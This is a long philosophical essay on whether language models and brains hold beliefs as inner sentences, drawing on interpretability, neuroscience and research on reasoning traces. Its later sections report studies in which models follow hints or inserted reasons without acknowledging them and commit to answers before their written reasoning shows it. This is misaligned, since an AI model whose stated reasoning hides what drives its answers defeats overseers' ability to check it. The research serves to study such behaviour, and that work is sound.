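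Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters of activation patterns. To find them, we would record the hidden units' activity for every proposition the network gets right and look for patterns that lie close together, because the next layer will treat these similarly. A cluster represents whatever its members have in common that matters to the task. If the patterns for "Dogs have fur", "Cats have fur" and "Dogs have paws" formed a cluster, its content might be that the input pairs a mammal with something mammals have. If the pattern for "Cats have legs" then fell into the same cluster, this would explain why the network gets that proposition right without having been trained on it.

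Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, gives real examples of this kind, such as NETtalk, a network that learned to turn spelling into speech sounds. It grouped its hidden patterns into vowels and consonants, although nobody had trained it to make that distinction. Shea also points out that networks with different weights can have the same clusters, which answers the complaint that networks storing the same information have nothing in common. He uses a proposal about vehicles to defend the claim that such networks have representations. A cluster can misrepresent if a new case falls into it without having the relevant property. But a cluster has no parts for a subject and a predicate, and the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) would represent specifically that dogs have fur only if it had its own cluster.

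Under Yetman's causal criterion, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. To apply this to "Dogs have fur", we would change an internal state of the network and see which answers changed.

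This test reveals parts that the other two criteria miss. When the network processes "Dogs have fur", the total input to the hidden units is a constant plus one contribution from the "dogs" digits and another from the "have fur" digits. The "have fur" contribution is the same when the network processes "Cats have fur". If we replace it with the contribution for "have fins", the answer changes from true to false, as it should for dogs. So the network has separable, reusable parts for what a proposition is about, even if it has no separate state for each thing it has learned. A system can therefore have constituents of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded and still lack propositional modularity. In this case, Ramsey and colleagues supplied the division into parts when they chose the input code, so the network didn't have to learn it.

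I think the causal criterion is the most useful of the three for the question of inner sentences, because it allows a vehicle to be a direction, a region or anything else the network uses as a unit. Its drawback is that researchers must already have some idea what to change, but clusters and dictionaries are good sources of ideas.

### What a belief box needs from overlapping parts

The belief-box theory requires parts that are separable, reusable and causally active. Overlapping directions can be approximately separable. Removing Rome from the sum of the Paris and Rome directions leaves Paris in place but raises its reading from 0.5 to 1, which would change how later layers respond to Paris. With thousands of dimensions, the typical overlap is only a few hundredths, so the same removal would hardly matter unless very many features were active at once.

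A reading of 0.97 can still count as a symbol being present if the network applies a threshold, as computers do with voltages. Shea gives the example of a computer that treats anything from 0 to 1.4 volts as 0 and anything higher as 1, so its symbols don't depend on the exact voltage. Similarly, a threshold can turn readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 from overlapping features into 1, 0 and 0. If a network corrected its readings like this at each step, small errors wouldn't have to build up over a long inference.

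Dictionaries are less helpful for showing that parts are reusable. An entry for Paris that is active in texts about food, history and tourism looks like a reusable symbol, but a larger dictionary might have a separate entry for each subject. A list of active entries also doesn't determine a proposition, because it has no grammar, as Chalmers pointed out about active concepts. Something else, such as the binding tags researchers found for names and countries, has to record how the parts fit together.

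There is good evidence that features are causally active. Moving activations between Wednesday and Thursday changes a model's output, and so does deleting the entries that recur across runs. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof that computing with features in superposition takes more resources than representing them. It is still possible in simple cases, and Elhage and colleagues built toy networks that computed absolute values this way.

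The discussion so far concerns the parts of a thought, and whether whole standing beliefs act separately is a further question. The Clouseau example could be adapted to test this. Researchers could train a model on two invented facts, either of which would show that the butler lied, and ask for an immediate verdict in many different contexts. They could then erase each fact in turn and measure how much the model's confidence fell. If only the fact about the hotel mattered in some contexts and only the fact about the train in others, the model would have the separately active states that Ramsey and colleagues thought a network like theirs could not have. If the two facts always contributed in the same proportion, their argument would apply to language models much as it did to a network with four hidden units.

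## The comparison with distributed coding in the human brain

Ramsey and colleagues argued that people have no beliefs if human memory stores its facts in the same shared connections. But most of us are surer that people have beliefs than we are of any theory of memory, so the argument can also run in the other direction:

1. People have beliefs.
2. These beliefs depend on activity and connections that extend over many neurons, most of which also contribute to other beliefs.
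3. If people have beliefs even though their brains work this way, then working this way doesn't prevent a system from having beliefs.
4. So a language model could have beliefs even though it spreads its information over many shared numbers.

This is a parity argument, which treats two cases alike unless someone finds a relevant difference. It answers one objection to machine belief but gives no reason to think that any machine believes anything. A spam filter can also spread its information over many shared weights, and few people think it has beliefs about email. To conclude that language models have beliefs, we would need to add that they resemble people in every other respect that matters to belief, which is much harder to defend.

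The argument also leaves open what form beliefs take. The neurons in the second premise might together make up inner sentences. The brain would then not be an example of belief without inner sentences, and a follower of Fodor could accept all four steps.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons have "mixed selectivity", which means that they respond to combinations of things and not to one thing alone. Such neurons are useful. Suppose an animal must press a lever when it sees a light or hears a tone, but not when it gets both. Neuron A fires for the light and neuron B for the tone. A later neuron that fires when a weighted sum of A and B is high enough can't solve this task, because if each input alone is enough to make it fire, both together will be too. Adding a neuron C that fires only for the combination solves the problem:

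| Light | Tone | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond to combinations of task features while the animals remember two pictures and their order. When the monkeys made mistakes, the researchers could still decode which pictures the animals had seen, but the responses to combinations were weaker.

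What a neuron responds to can also depend on the task. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that some human neurons represent different things in a spatial task and a memory task. If so, we can't always tell what a neuron stands for by looking at that neuron alone, and the same is true of many units in a language model.

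### Cells that respond to one person

Other neurons are much more selective. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use these electrodes to record single neurons. In the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, researchers have found "concept cells". *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes neurons that respond to different photos of Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name.

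Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. (A unit is one neuron, or a few whose signals the researchers couldn't separate.) Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name of the thing pictured. The patients then learned a story that linked 6 to 12 pictures. When they recalled an item, concept cells for that item in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more, even before its picture appeared on the screen.

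A state that is active whether someone sees a face, reads a name or remembers a person looks a lot like an inner word, though the match isn't perfect. One cell responded to the actor Mr. T and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. A cell that responds to only one picture in an experiment might also respond to many things the researchers didn't show. Some researchers propose that certain cells respond to visual similarities between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that these responses, at around 438 milliseconds, come too late for visual perception, and that the study behind the proposal showed each picture only once.

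Even if brain cells represented individual concepts as precisely as words do, their activity would not necessarily form an inner sentence. When the patients slept after learning the story, the cells that represented its contents became active together, but not in the order of the story. The next morning, the patients still recalled about 94 per cent of the items correctly. The brain must therefore store the order by some means other than replaying these cells in sequence.

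Concept cells also may not hold most standing beliefs. A patient known as H.M. had his medial temporal lobe surgically removed on both sides. He could no longer form new memories of events, but he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that the hippocampus links the elements of personal experiences, while general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, depends on networks spread across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If they are right, people can keep many of their beliefs after losing the region whose cells are most like words, which supports the second premise of the parity argument.

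### How the brain keeps track of who did what to whom

Frankland and Greene used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow, to study how people understand sentences. In a 2015 experiment described on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2015), they trained a classifier to distinguish sentences such as "John kicked Mary" from "Mary kicked John", whether active or passive, by activity in part of the left temporal lobe. The classifier was right about 57 per cent of the time. The blog objects that people almost never confuse such sentences, but accepts that the scanner may be too imprecise to pick up everything the region represents.

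A second region carried the same information about equally well. Frankland and Greene saw reason to discount it because only activity in the first region predicted how the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to sentences such as "The grandfather kicked the baby". The amygdala responded less when the baby did the kicking.

Decoding information from a brain scan, like probing a language model, therefore doesn't show that the rest of the system uses that information. The link with the amygdala is some evidence of use, but it is only a correlation. Stronger evidence comes from patients with damage to the temporal region, who have difficulty working out who did what to whom. But no one can swap the roles of John and Mary in a person's brain and see whether the person's answer changes, as researchers have done with binding tags in language models.

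In *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, Frankland and Greene (2020) scanned people as they read 240 sentences made from six animal nouns and eight verbs, such as "The hawk surprised the moose". For each of 48 people, they fitted statistical models to the brain's responses to 200 sentences and tested how well the models predicted responses to the other 40.

Narrow roles, such as cow-as-approacher, gave the best predictions in a region of prefrontal cortex. This region seemed to use the same pattern for "The cow approached the goose" and "The cow approached the hawk". The left temporal region seemed to use broad roles, such as cow-as-agent, whatever the verb, but this result was weaker and was not statistically significant in one of the main tests. In part of the hippocampus, sentences that shared a narrow role produced less similar activity than sentences that didn't, which might help people distinguish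 similar events. The 2015 experiment had suggested that neighbouring areas of the temporal region specialise in agents and patients, but the new data did not support strict specialisation.

Cow-as-approacher resembles the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, because it may share only a label with cow-as-approached. The broad model needed 24 combinations of animal and role, compared with 96 for the narrow one, but it still treated cow-as-agent and cow-as-patient as separate variables. Its success therefore doesn't show that the brain uses one representation of a cow in both roles. The results don't rule this out either, because in Smolensky's tensor products the same filler also produces different patterns when the network binds it to different roles.

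*Decoding words during sentence production* (2025) looked for patterns of brain activity that stay the same when a word is used in different settings. Using electrodes on the surface of patients' brains, the researchers trained classifiers to recognize each word from activity recorded while patients named single pictures. They then applied the classifiers to activity recorded while the patients described events. In active sentences, the classifiers detected both nouns in the order the patients said them. Some of the activity for a word is therefore the same whether a patient says it alone or in a sentence. This shared activity could represent the concept, but it could also be a plan for saying the word.

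These experiments don't show how the brain represents a belief, because someone who reads that a hawk surprised a moose will usually understand the sentence without believing it happened. The binding experiments on language models have the same limitation. The evidence for the second premise is therefore indirect, although few neuroscientists would expect to find each belief in its own neuron.

### Symbols that run on neurons

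Defenders of inner sentences can accept all of this evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the mind to a program, which can run on different kinds of hardware. On their view, distributed coding is how the brain implements symbols, and a psychologist who wants to know how people reason can ignore it.

In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (2023), Kazanina and Poeppel go further and look for the symbols in the brain. Their main example is the system rodents use to navigate. A "border cell" fires when a rat is next to an edge of its surroundings, such as a wall or a drop. It responds to edges of different colours and textures, including ones new to the rat, and in one experiment a cell stopped responding to a wall when researchers raised the wall out of the rat's way. Kazanina and Poeppel conclude that such a cell implements the predicate BOUNDARY(X), where X is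 a location. They compare concept cells to names.

Kazanina and Poeppel also describe cells that respond to a combination of place and direction. One such cell might fire when a rat is in the north-east corner facing south. In a new enclosure, the same cell might fire when the rat is in the centre, still facing south. They think this shows that neurons can form new conjunctions as needed.

It is less clear that border cells are predicates in the sense the language of thought requires. A cell that fires whenever there is a wall to the rat's south could express a whole proposition without having separate parts, like the single unit that is active when John smokes. In *Why the neural ingredients for a language of thought are not like spatial cells* (2024), van Bree also objects that place cells often respond to unrelated locations in different environments, whereas an inner language needs a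 stable vocabulary. Kazanina and Poeppel see this flexibility as an advantage, because the brain can reuse a limited set of cells to represent whatever is currently relevant. That would make place cells more like temporary variables than words. Kazanina and Poeppel also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how neurons represent negation, quantifiers such as "all", or predicates with more than one argument.

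The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues, more radically, that connections between neurons can't store symbols, because a pattern of connection strengths isn't something a computation can retrieve and combine with others. Some researchers have suggested that neurons instead store memories and compute internally, using molecules such as RNA. If each cell stored discrete symbols in this way, standing beliefs might not be distributed as the parity argument assumes, and its second premise could be false. However, most neuroscientists think that memory depends on connections. Language models also weaken Gallistel's general argument, since they store many facts in connection weights and can use some of them to infer others.

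In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that evidence about the brain bears on more than implementation, because hardware limits which architectures a system can have, and the architecture limits which programs it can run. He thinks Fodor's theory requires digital symbols, which are discrete states from a finite list that a system can reliably tell apart. He argues that brains don't use such symbols, and that the evidence favours a "nonclassical" language of thought, in which some neural representations share some of the structure of language but aren't digital.

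Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper objected that messy neural activity might implement a digital system at a higher level, as one computer can simulate another. Piccinini answers that a computer needs digital memory and addresses to run such a simulation, so the readers assume what they need to show. This answer seems too quick, because the readers suggested only that the overall activity of many neurons might follow the rules of a symbol system, not that the brain stores a simulation program. Whether it does follow such rules is an empirical question, as Piccinini's own argument implies.

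### Whether transformers can use the same reply

If a symbol system can run on neurons, one might also run on a transformer's vectors. So a follower of Fodor who says that human neurons implement a symbol system can't deny that language models have beliefs merely because they compute with lists of numbers.

Transformers run on digital chips, but this doesn't give them the symbols that Fodor's theory requires. The digits encode numbers such as 0.37, not Paris or France. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that we know exactly how the hardware works and which matrix multiplications it performs, but this doesn't tell us what procedures a model has learned. If a model has inner sentences, they must be in the patterns that training produced.

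The strength of the reply depends on the evidence for such patterns. In small language models, researchers have found a grid that links people to places by relations such as "lives in", and have changed the models' answers by moving words around it. But Kazanina and Poeppel can't yet say how neurons represent a relation between two things. In this respect, the direct evidence for structured representations is better for models than for brains. The evidence for inner sentences in people comes mainly from how they think and behave.

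Language models may also weaken the case for symbols in the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that if networks can match human performance without implementing symbols, it is fair to ask why we should think that human brains implement them. A model that reasoned as systematically as people without anything like a symbol would undermine the inference from systematic thought to inner sentences. If a model with that ability turned out to have symbols, the inference would look stronger, and a follower of Fodor would have to take the possibility of machine belief seriously.

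### Which differences matter to belief

Many differences between brains and language models seem irrelevant to belief. Neurons are living cells that communicate with brief electrical pulses, while a model multiplies numbers on silicon chips. These differences matter only if they affect what a system can represent and how it can use its representations, and it would be chauvinistic to insist on them for their own sake.

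A more important difference is that people can learn a fact once and remember it for years. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which neurons quickly began to respond to a picture after the patient learned to associate it with another one. A language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it might accept a correction from one user and then repeat the mistake to the next. In this respect it responds to evidence less well than a person does. But H.M. also formed few lasting memories after his operation, and no one would conclude that he had stopped believing what he already knew. Fixed weights limit which new beliefs a model can keep, but they don't show that it has no beliefs from training.

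Signals in the brain can pass repeatedly through the same circuits, which is called recurrence. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass, and this affects how well it can reason from its beliefs. The lack of loops seems less relevant to whether it has beliefs, since a person who couldn't follow a long argument could still believe that Paris is in France. Looped transformers and written reasoning also reduce this difference from the brain.

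Perception and action matter partly because they help give representations their meaning. A concept cell for Jennifer Aniston responds to her face as well as her name, while a model trained only on text has no access to her face. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test of an early model, GPT-3.5, that shows how this lack of perception can lead to mistakes. In the original version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about its contents. GPT-3.5 could handle this version, but it often wrongly predicted that the person would still be misled if the bag was transparent. In a later study, many such errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what transparency implied. The models often failed because they lacked information about transparent bags, not because they couldn't represent what someone believes.

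People believe many things they have only read or heard about, such as that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The words they use for these things get their meaning partly from other people, and a language model's words might too. Many current models also take in images and use software, which gives them more direct contact with some of the things they describe.

People need food and rest, which gives them goals that last from day to day, while a language model's goals often come from the latest prompt. There is a stronger case for calling a representation a belief if it can guide action over time, helping someone find lunch today and plan a trip next month, than if it affects only the next answer, even if both representations are equally distributed.

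## Written reasoning and written memory as the sentences a model believes

A language model writes some of the sentences it uses, so they are easy to find. Before answering a hard question, many models produce a reasoning trace, which might include "If it is raining, the match is off. It is raining. So the match is off." This text has much of what a follower of Fodor thinks an inner code needs. The same words recur in different sentences, grammar shows who did what to whom, and "if" and "not" are separate parts. Perhaps these sentences are the vehicles of some of the model's beliefs.

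This proposal has two versions. The first is about reasoning traces, which a model writes for a single answer, so they could hold only short-lived beliefs. The second is about agents that keep memories and plans in text files and consult them later, so the files could also hold standing beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the second version in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main example is a group of characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each character's observations in English. GPT-3.5 rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

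Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a character believes that P if its memory file contains a sentence that means P. Such sentences can be true or false and help cause the character's actions, so they seem to meet Fodor's conditions for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these characters have a language of thought, and that it is English.

Their account of desire fits Fodor's theory less well. They identify a desire for P with the sentence "You desire that P" in the same file, whereas Fodor put the sentence P itself in a different box. Taken literally, "You desire that P" states a fact about the character, and people can believe that they want something without wanting it. The sentence works as a desire only because the model treats it as a goal, so its role depends on more than its text.

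### Whether the text causes the answer

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a reasoning model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Similarly, the text so far determines what the model writes next, apart from random choices between likely words. But that text includes the question, so a model could answer from the question and ignore its written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and one around it.

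Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that how much a model's answer depended on its written reasoning varied by task. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of people own at least four. When they changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning, it went on to calculate 6 per cent and chose a wrong answer.

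Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted whole sentences into the models' reasoning traces, giving a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The models included the obvious choice over 99 per cent of the time without the insertion and between 7 and 44 per cent of the time with it, depending on the model and the reason.

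A trace can matter even if many of its sentences don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored single steps by slightly altering their numbers and measuring the change in the probability of the model's original answer. The score is

½(|N| + |S|)

where N is the change when the earlier steps are intact, and S is the change when the earlier steps are altered too. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 in the first case and from 0.60 to 0.20 in the second. The score is then ½(0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a recent open model, scored 0.005 or less. Such steps were nearly idle, like the text on Stich's imaginary screen. Some may have been idle only because other steps contained the same information, and a person's beliefs can be redundant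 in that way too.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models settle on an answer while their traces still read as if they were undecided. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level scientific reasoning. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point. They also used "forced answering", in which they interrupted the trace and made the model choose. In the third method, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge whether the model being tested had committed to an answer.

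On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the probe and Gemini improved. A gap near zero means that the answer became readable from the text at about the same rate as from the activations. The gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

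DeepSeek-R1 was given a question about what people had meant by "New World Order". The probe was over 90 per cent confident of the model's answer before the trace began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Much of this writing was unnecessary. Stopping traces on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy.

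In other cases the text did track a change of mind. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer based on the older Python 2. At step 38, the trace began discussing the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer at about the same time. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote things like "wait" less often when it was already sure. Its traces on MMLU-Redux contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step when the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise.

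It is less clear whether the writing or the internal change came first. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. With GPT-OSS, the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. Both patterns depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they allowed between the two events.

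A probe that predicts a model's answer shows only that the model is on course to give that answer, not that it believes it. Still, if DeepSeek-R1 had a belief about the New World Order before it wrote anything, that belief can't have been carried by a sentence in the reasoning trace. The proposal that written sentences carry a model's beliefs is more plausible for hard questions, where the model seems to work out the answer as it writes.

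### Whether models process the text by form

The mechanism that inferred "the match is off" responded to the form of two sentences. A reasoning trace can play the role of Fodor's inner sentences only if the model uses it in a similar way, and the trace's resemblance to a derivation isn't enough to show that the model uses it this way.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small transformers on artificial word problems so that a program could check every step of the models' reasoning. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about its manatees and their organs. A model trained only on valid reasoning traces almost always wrote valid ones for problems of familiar length. On the longest new problems, 31.6 per cent of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. Over half of these invalid traces had correct grammar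 and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step could add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still reach the right total because both numbers were 21.

The researchers trained other models on traces that belonged to unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82 per cent of problems whose length was within the training range. Most of the successes were on short problems, which a model can apparently solve without help from the text. On the longest problems in that range, they got about 20 per cent right, compared with 99 per cent for the model trained on valid traces. On problems longer than those in training, they did little better than a program that always answered zero.

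More surprisingly, a model trained on slightly scrambled traces answered 60 per cent of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained on intact traces, even though all the traces it produced failed the checks. With more scrambling, accuracy fell to 28 per cent. These models evidently didn't need grammatical sentences, but they did need some order in the text. They had only 124 million parameters and were trained only on these problems, so they may have learned a looser code that a model trained on ordinary English wouldn't use. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also found that training on traces unrelated to the problem could help models with planning, sometimes more than training on valid traces did.

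Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show how a trace could work as a private code. The sequence starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and one can calculate each number from the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so that its trace starts 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Anyone who took these numbers at face value would misread them all, but the program would process them by form and get the right result. Fodor could accept such a code, since he never said that inner sentences were in English. But we attributed sentence structure to traces because we could read them as English. If a model used a private code, researchers would have to find out whether the code had that structure.

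The tests by Lanham and colleagues give some evidence that ordinary traces aren't in a private code. When another model reworded part of the trace, performance stayed about the same, as expected if the model was using what the sentences mean in English. The television example also supports this, since the model reached the result that the changed number implied.

### Sentences a model only tries out

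A trace can't be a belief box as it stands, because it contains guesses, suppositions and mistakes that the model later corrects. A model might write "Suppose there is a largest prime number", derive a contradiction and conclude that there isn't one. The supposition helps to cause the conclusion, but it would be a mistake for the model to use it as a premise in the next problem. Words such as "suppose" and "therefore" help distinguish some suppositions from conclusions, but many sentences have no such marker, and the model can later withdraw an apparent assertion by writing "wait, that's wrong".

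Hao and colleagues found that the position of a sentence also matters. In a case study, they put an instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln in three places. The model treated it as the user's wish when it was in the user's message. When it was in the system prompt, where developers put general instructions, the model attributed it to "the assistant's think section". The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" only when the instruction was in the trace. The trace therefore worked a little like one of Fodor's boxes, where a sentence's role depends on its location. This role was closer to intention than to belief, and it was limited. When the researchers asked why an item was missing, the models acknowledged the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 per cent of cases if it expressed hatred of humans, and in 14 to 71 per cent if it was plausible.

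Other evidence suggests that whether a written sentence acts as a premise depends partly on the model's internal state. Zhao and colleagues altered earlier numbers in a reasoning trace but left a later, correct self-check in place. The model sometimes followed the self-check and sometimes ignored it and gave the wrong answer. They then compared activations at steps that had a large effect with those at steps that had little, and found a direction that separated them. Adding this direction at a step could make the model use a self-check it had been ignoring. The self-check's wording was the same with and without the added direction, so the text alone can't have determined whether it acted as a premise.

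### Whose meaning the words have

A shopping list means what it does because people read and write English. If a model's reasoning trace has meaning only in this way, its sentences look more like marks we can interpret than like the model's beliefs. Fodor's theory requires inner sentences whose meaning doesn't depend on a reader.

Chalmers describes traces as "pre-interpreted" because they are in a language researchers already understand. He also thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use, as people partly do. Inheriting a word's meaning from a community is different from needing a reader to give meaning to each sentence. The inserted "24" or "20" affects the next line even if nobody reads the trace, and the effect fits what the number means in English.

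Inherited meaning is not enough for belief. The models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on mismatched traces wrote good English about quantities from other problems. It would be odd to say they believed these sentences, because the sentences had no sensible connection to the models' answers. We can infer what a model believes from a word's public meaning only if the model uses the word in a way that fits that meaning.

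### Inner speech and Otto's notebook

People also reason in words, aloud and silently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech*, philosophers disagree about whether inner speech is a form of speech, a form of thought, both or neither. It differs from Mentalese because it uses a natural language or represents parts of one. Munroe, in *Talking to Ourselves*, argues that inner speech is sometimes necessary for thinking with concepts, but Fedorenko and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no form of thought tested so far requires language. A person might need words for a long calculation but not to believe that there is a mug on the desk, much as models seem to need written reasoning for hard questions but not for easy ones. Buckner proposes that language models could serve as inner speech in larger systems. If so, the believer would be the whole system, not the language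 model alone.

Written memory has a closer parallel in a thought experiment that Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Philosophy Now's *The Notebook* quotes their conclusion that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street "even before consulting his notebook", because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

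If they are right, a sentence in an agent's file could be a standing belief of the system made up of the model and the file. Coding agents such as Claude Code already work somewhat like Otto. Upadhyaya points out that these agents look things up in files and version histories as needed instead of holding everything internally. A file can also persist from one session to the next, which removes one reason to doubt that agents have lasting beliefs.

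Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that human memory reconstructs and checks information, whereas Otto's notebook only stores it. The objection is weaker against the Smallville characters, because the model rates and summarises their memories. But the file itself only stores text, so if someone secretly added "The party is cancelled", whether the character came to believe it would depend on whether the model accepted the line, just as Otto might notice that an entry wasn't in his handwriting.

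Otto can use his notebook only because he can read. Similarly, a sentence in an agent's file has no effect until a model turns it into activation vectors and computes with them. The file therefore explains only part of the agent's reasoning. When an agent reads "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" and concludes that Sven loves pasta, the file contains the premises, but the model uses its activation vectors to match the two uses of "Italian".

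### What language models show about language and thought

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He attributes this to language leaving out most of the detail that makes prediction hard. The text of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes about 2.5. There are also far fewer possible next words than possible next frames. In a note added in 2026, Rothschild says that reasoning models support his conclusions.

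This makes natural language a good candidate for a medium of thought, but it doesn't show that thought must be in words. The benefit might come from training on text that already sorts the world into useful categories, and a model could represent those categories in vectors. Rothschild also argues that language models refute Fodor's claim that a system needs a language of thought before it can learn to reason in a natural language. They seem to be a counterexample to that claim, but they are weaker evidence against a language of thought in general, because training on English could produce an inner code.

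### Reasoning without words

Some models can reason at length without writing words. In Coconut, a method researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model's last activation vector becomes its next input instead of a word. Geiping and colleagues built a model in 2025 that repeats a block of layers before choosing each word, so it can do more processing without writing more. GPT-6 Astra works similarly if it is a looped transformer, as Subramani suspects.

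Another method, "soft thinking", is halfway between words and vectors. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, an ordinary trace has to contain one or the other. In soft thinking, the next input is

0.6 × (vector for "Paris") + 0.4 × (vector for "Lyon")

This blend is closer to a degree of belief than to a sentence because it keeps both possibilities open. But *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models given such blends mostly follow the most probable word, so they tend not to use the other possibilities.

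Even models that write out their reasoning may carry out important steps without writing them down. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced reasoning traces with dots, but Gemini 3 Pro later did better on two-step questions when the prompt contained a string of irrelevant numbers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) locates reasoning in internal states instead of the text. Unwritten reasoning would be a problem for the view that written sentences are a model's beliefs, but not necessarily for Fodor, who could look for recombinable parts in the model's internal vectors.

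### Beliefs a model acts on without writing them

Models often leave out of their traces things that affected their answers. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models would follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues reported similar results in 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that some newer models do mention hints, but mainly in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its final answers. (Such figures depend on the judge, and two automatic methods in that study disagreed by 13 percentage points on how often models were faithful overall.)

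A reasoning trace can leave out something that influenced the answer and still affect the answer itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and one of its tests replaces the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changes. A belief box wouldn't have to contain a complete explanation of every decision either. But omissions do show that models act on information they haven't written down. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search for factors that consistently influence a model's decisions but that the model never cites as reasons, and reports one in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. If the model has a belief about applicants that explains this pattern, its trace doesn't state it.

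The account also leaves out most of what a model knows. A model that writes "Paris is in France" in a trace already had that information in its weights, and a model that answers "France" immediately may write no trace. An agent's file might record that a friend is arriving in Paris on Tuesday, but probably not that Paris is a city, that friends are people or that Tuesday comes after Monday, though the agent needs these facts too to meet the right train. If these are beliefs, their vehicles are in the weights and activations, which contain no written words.
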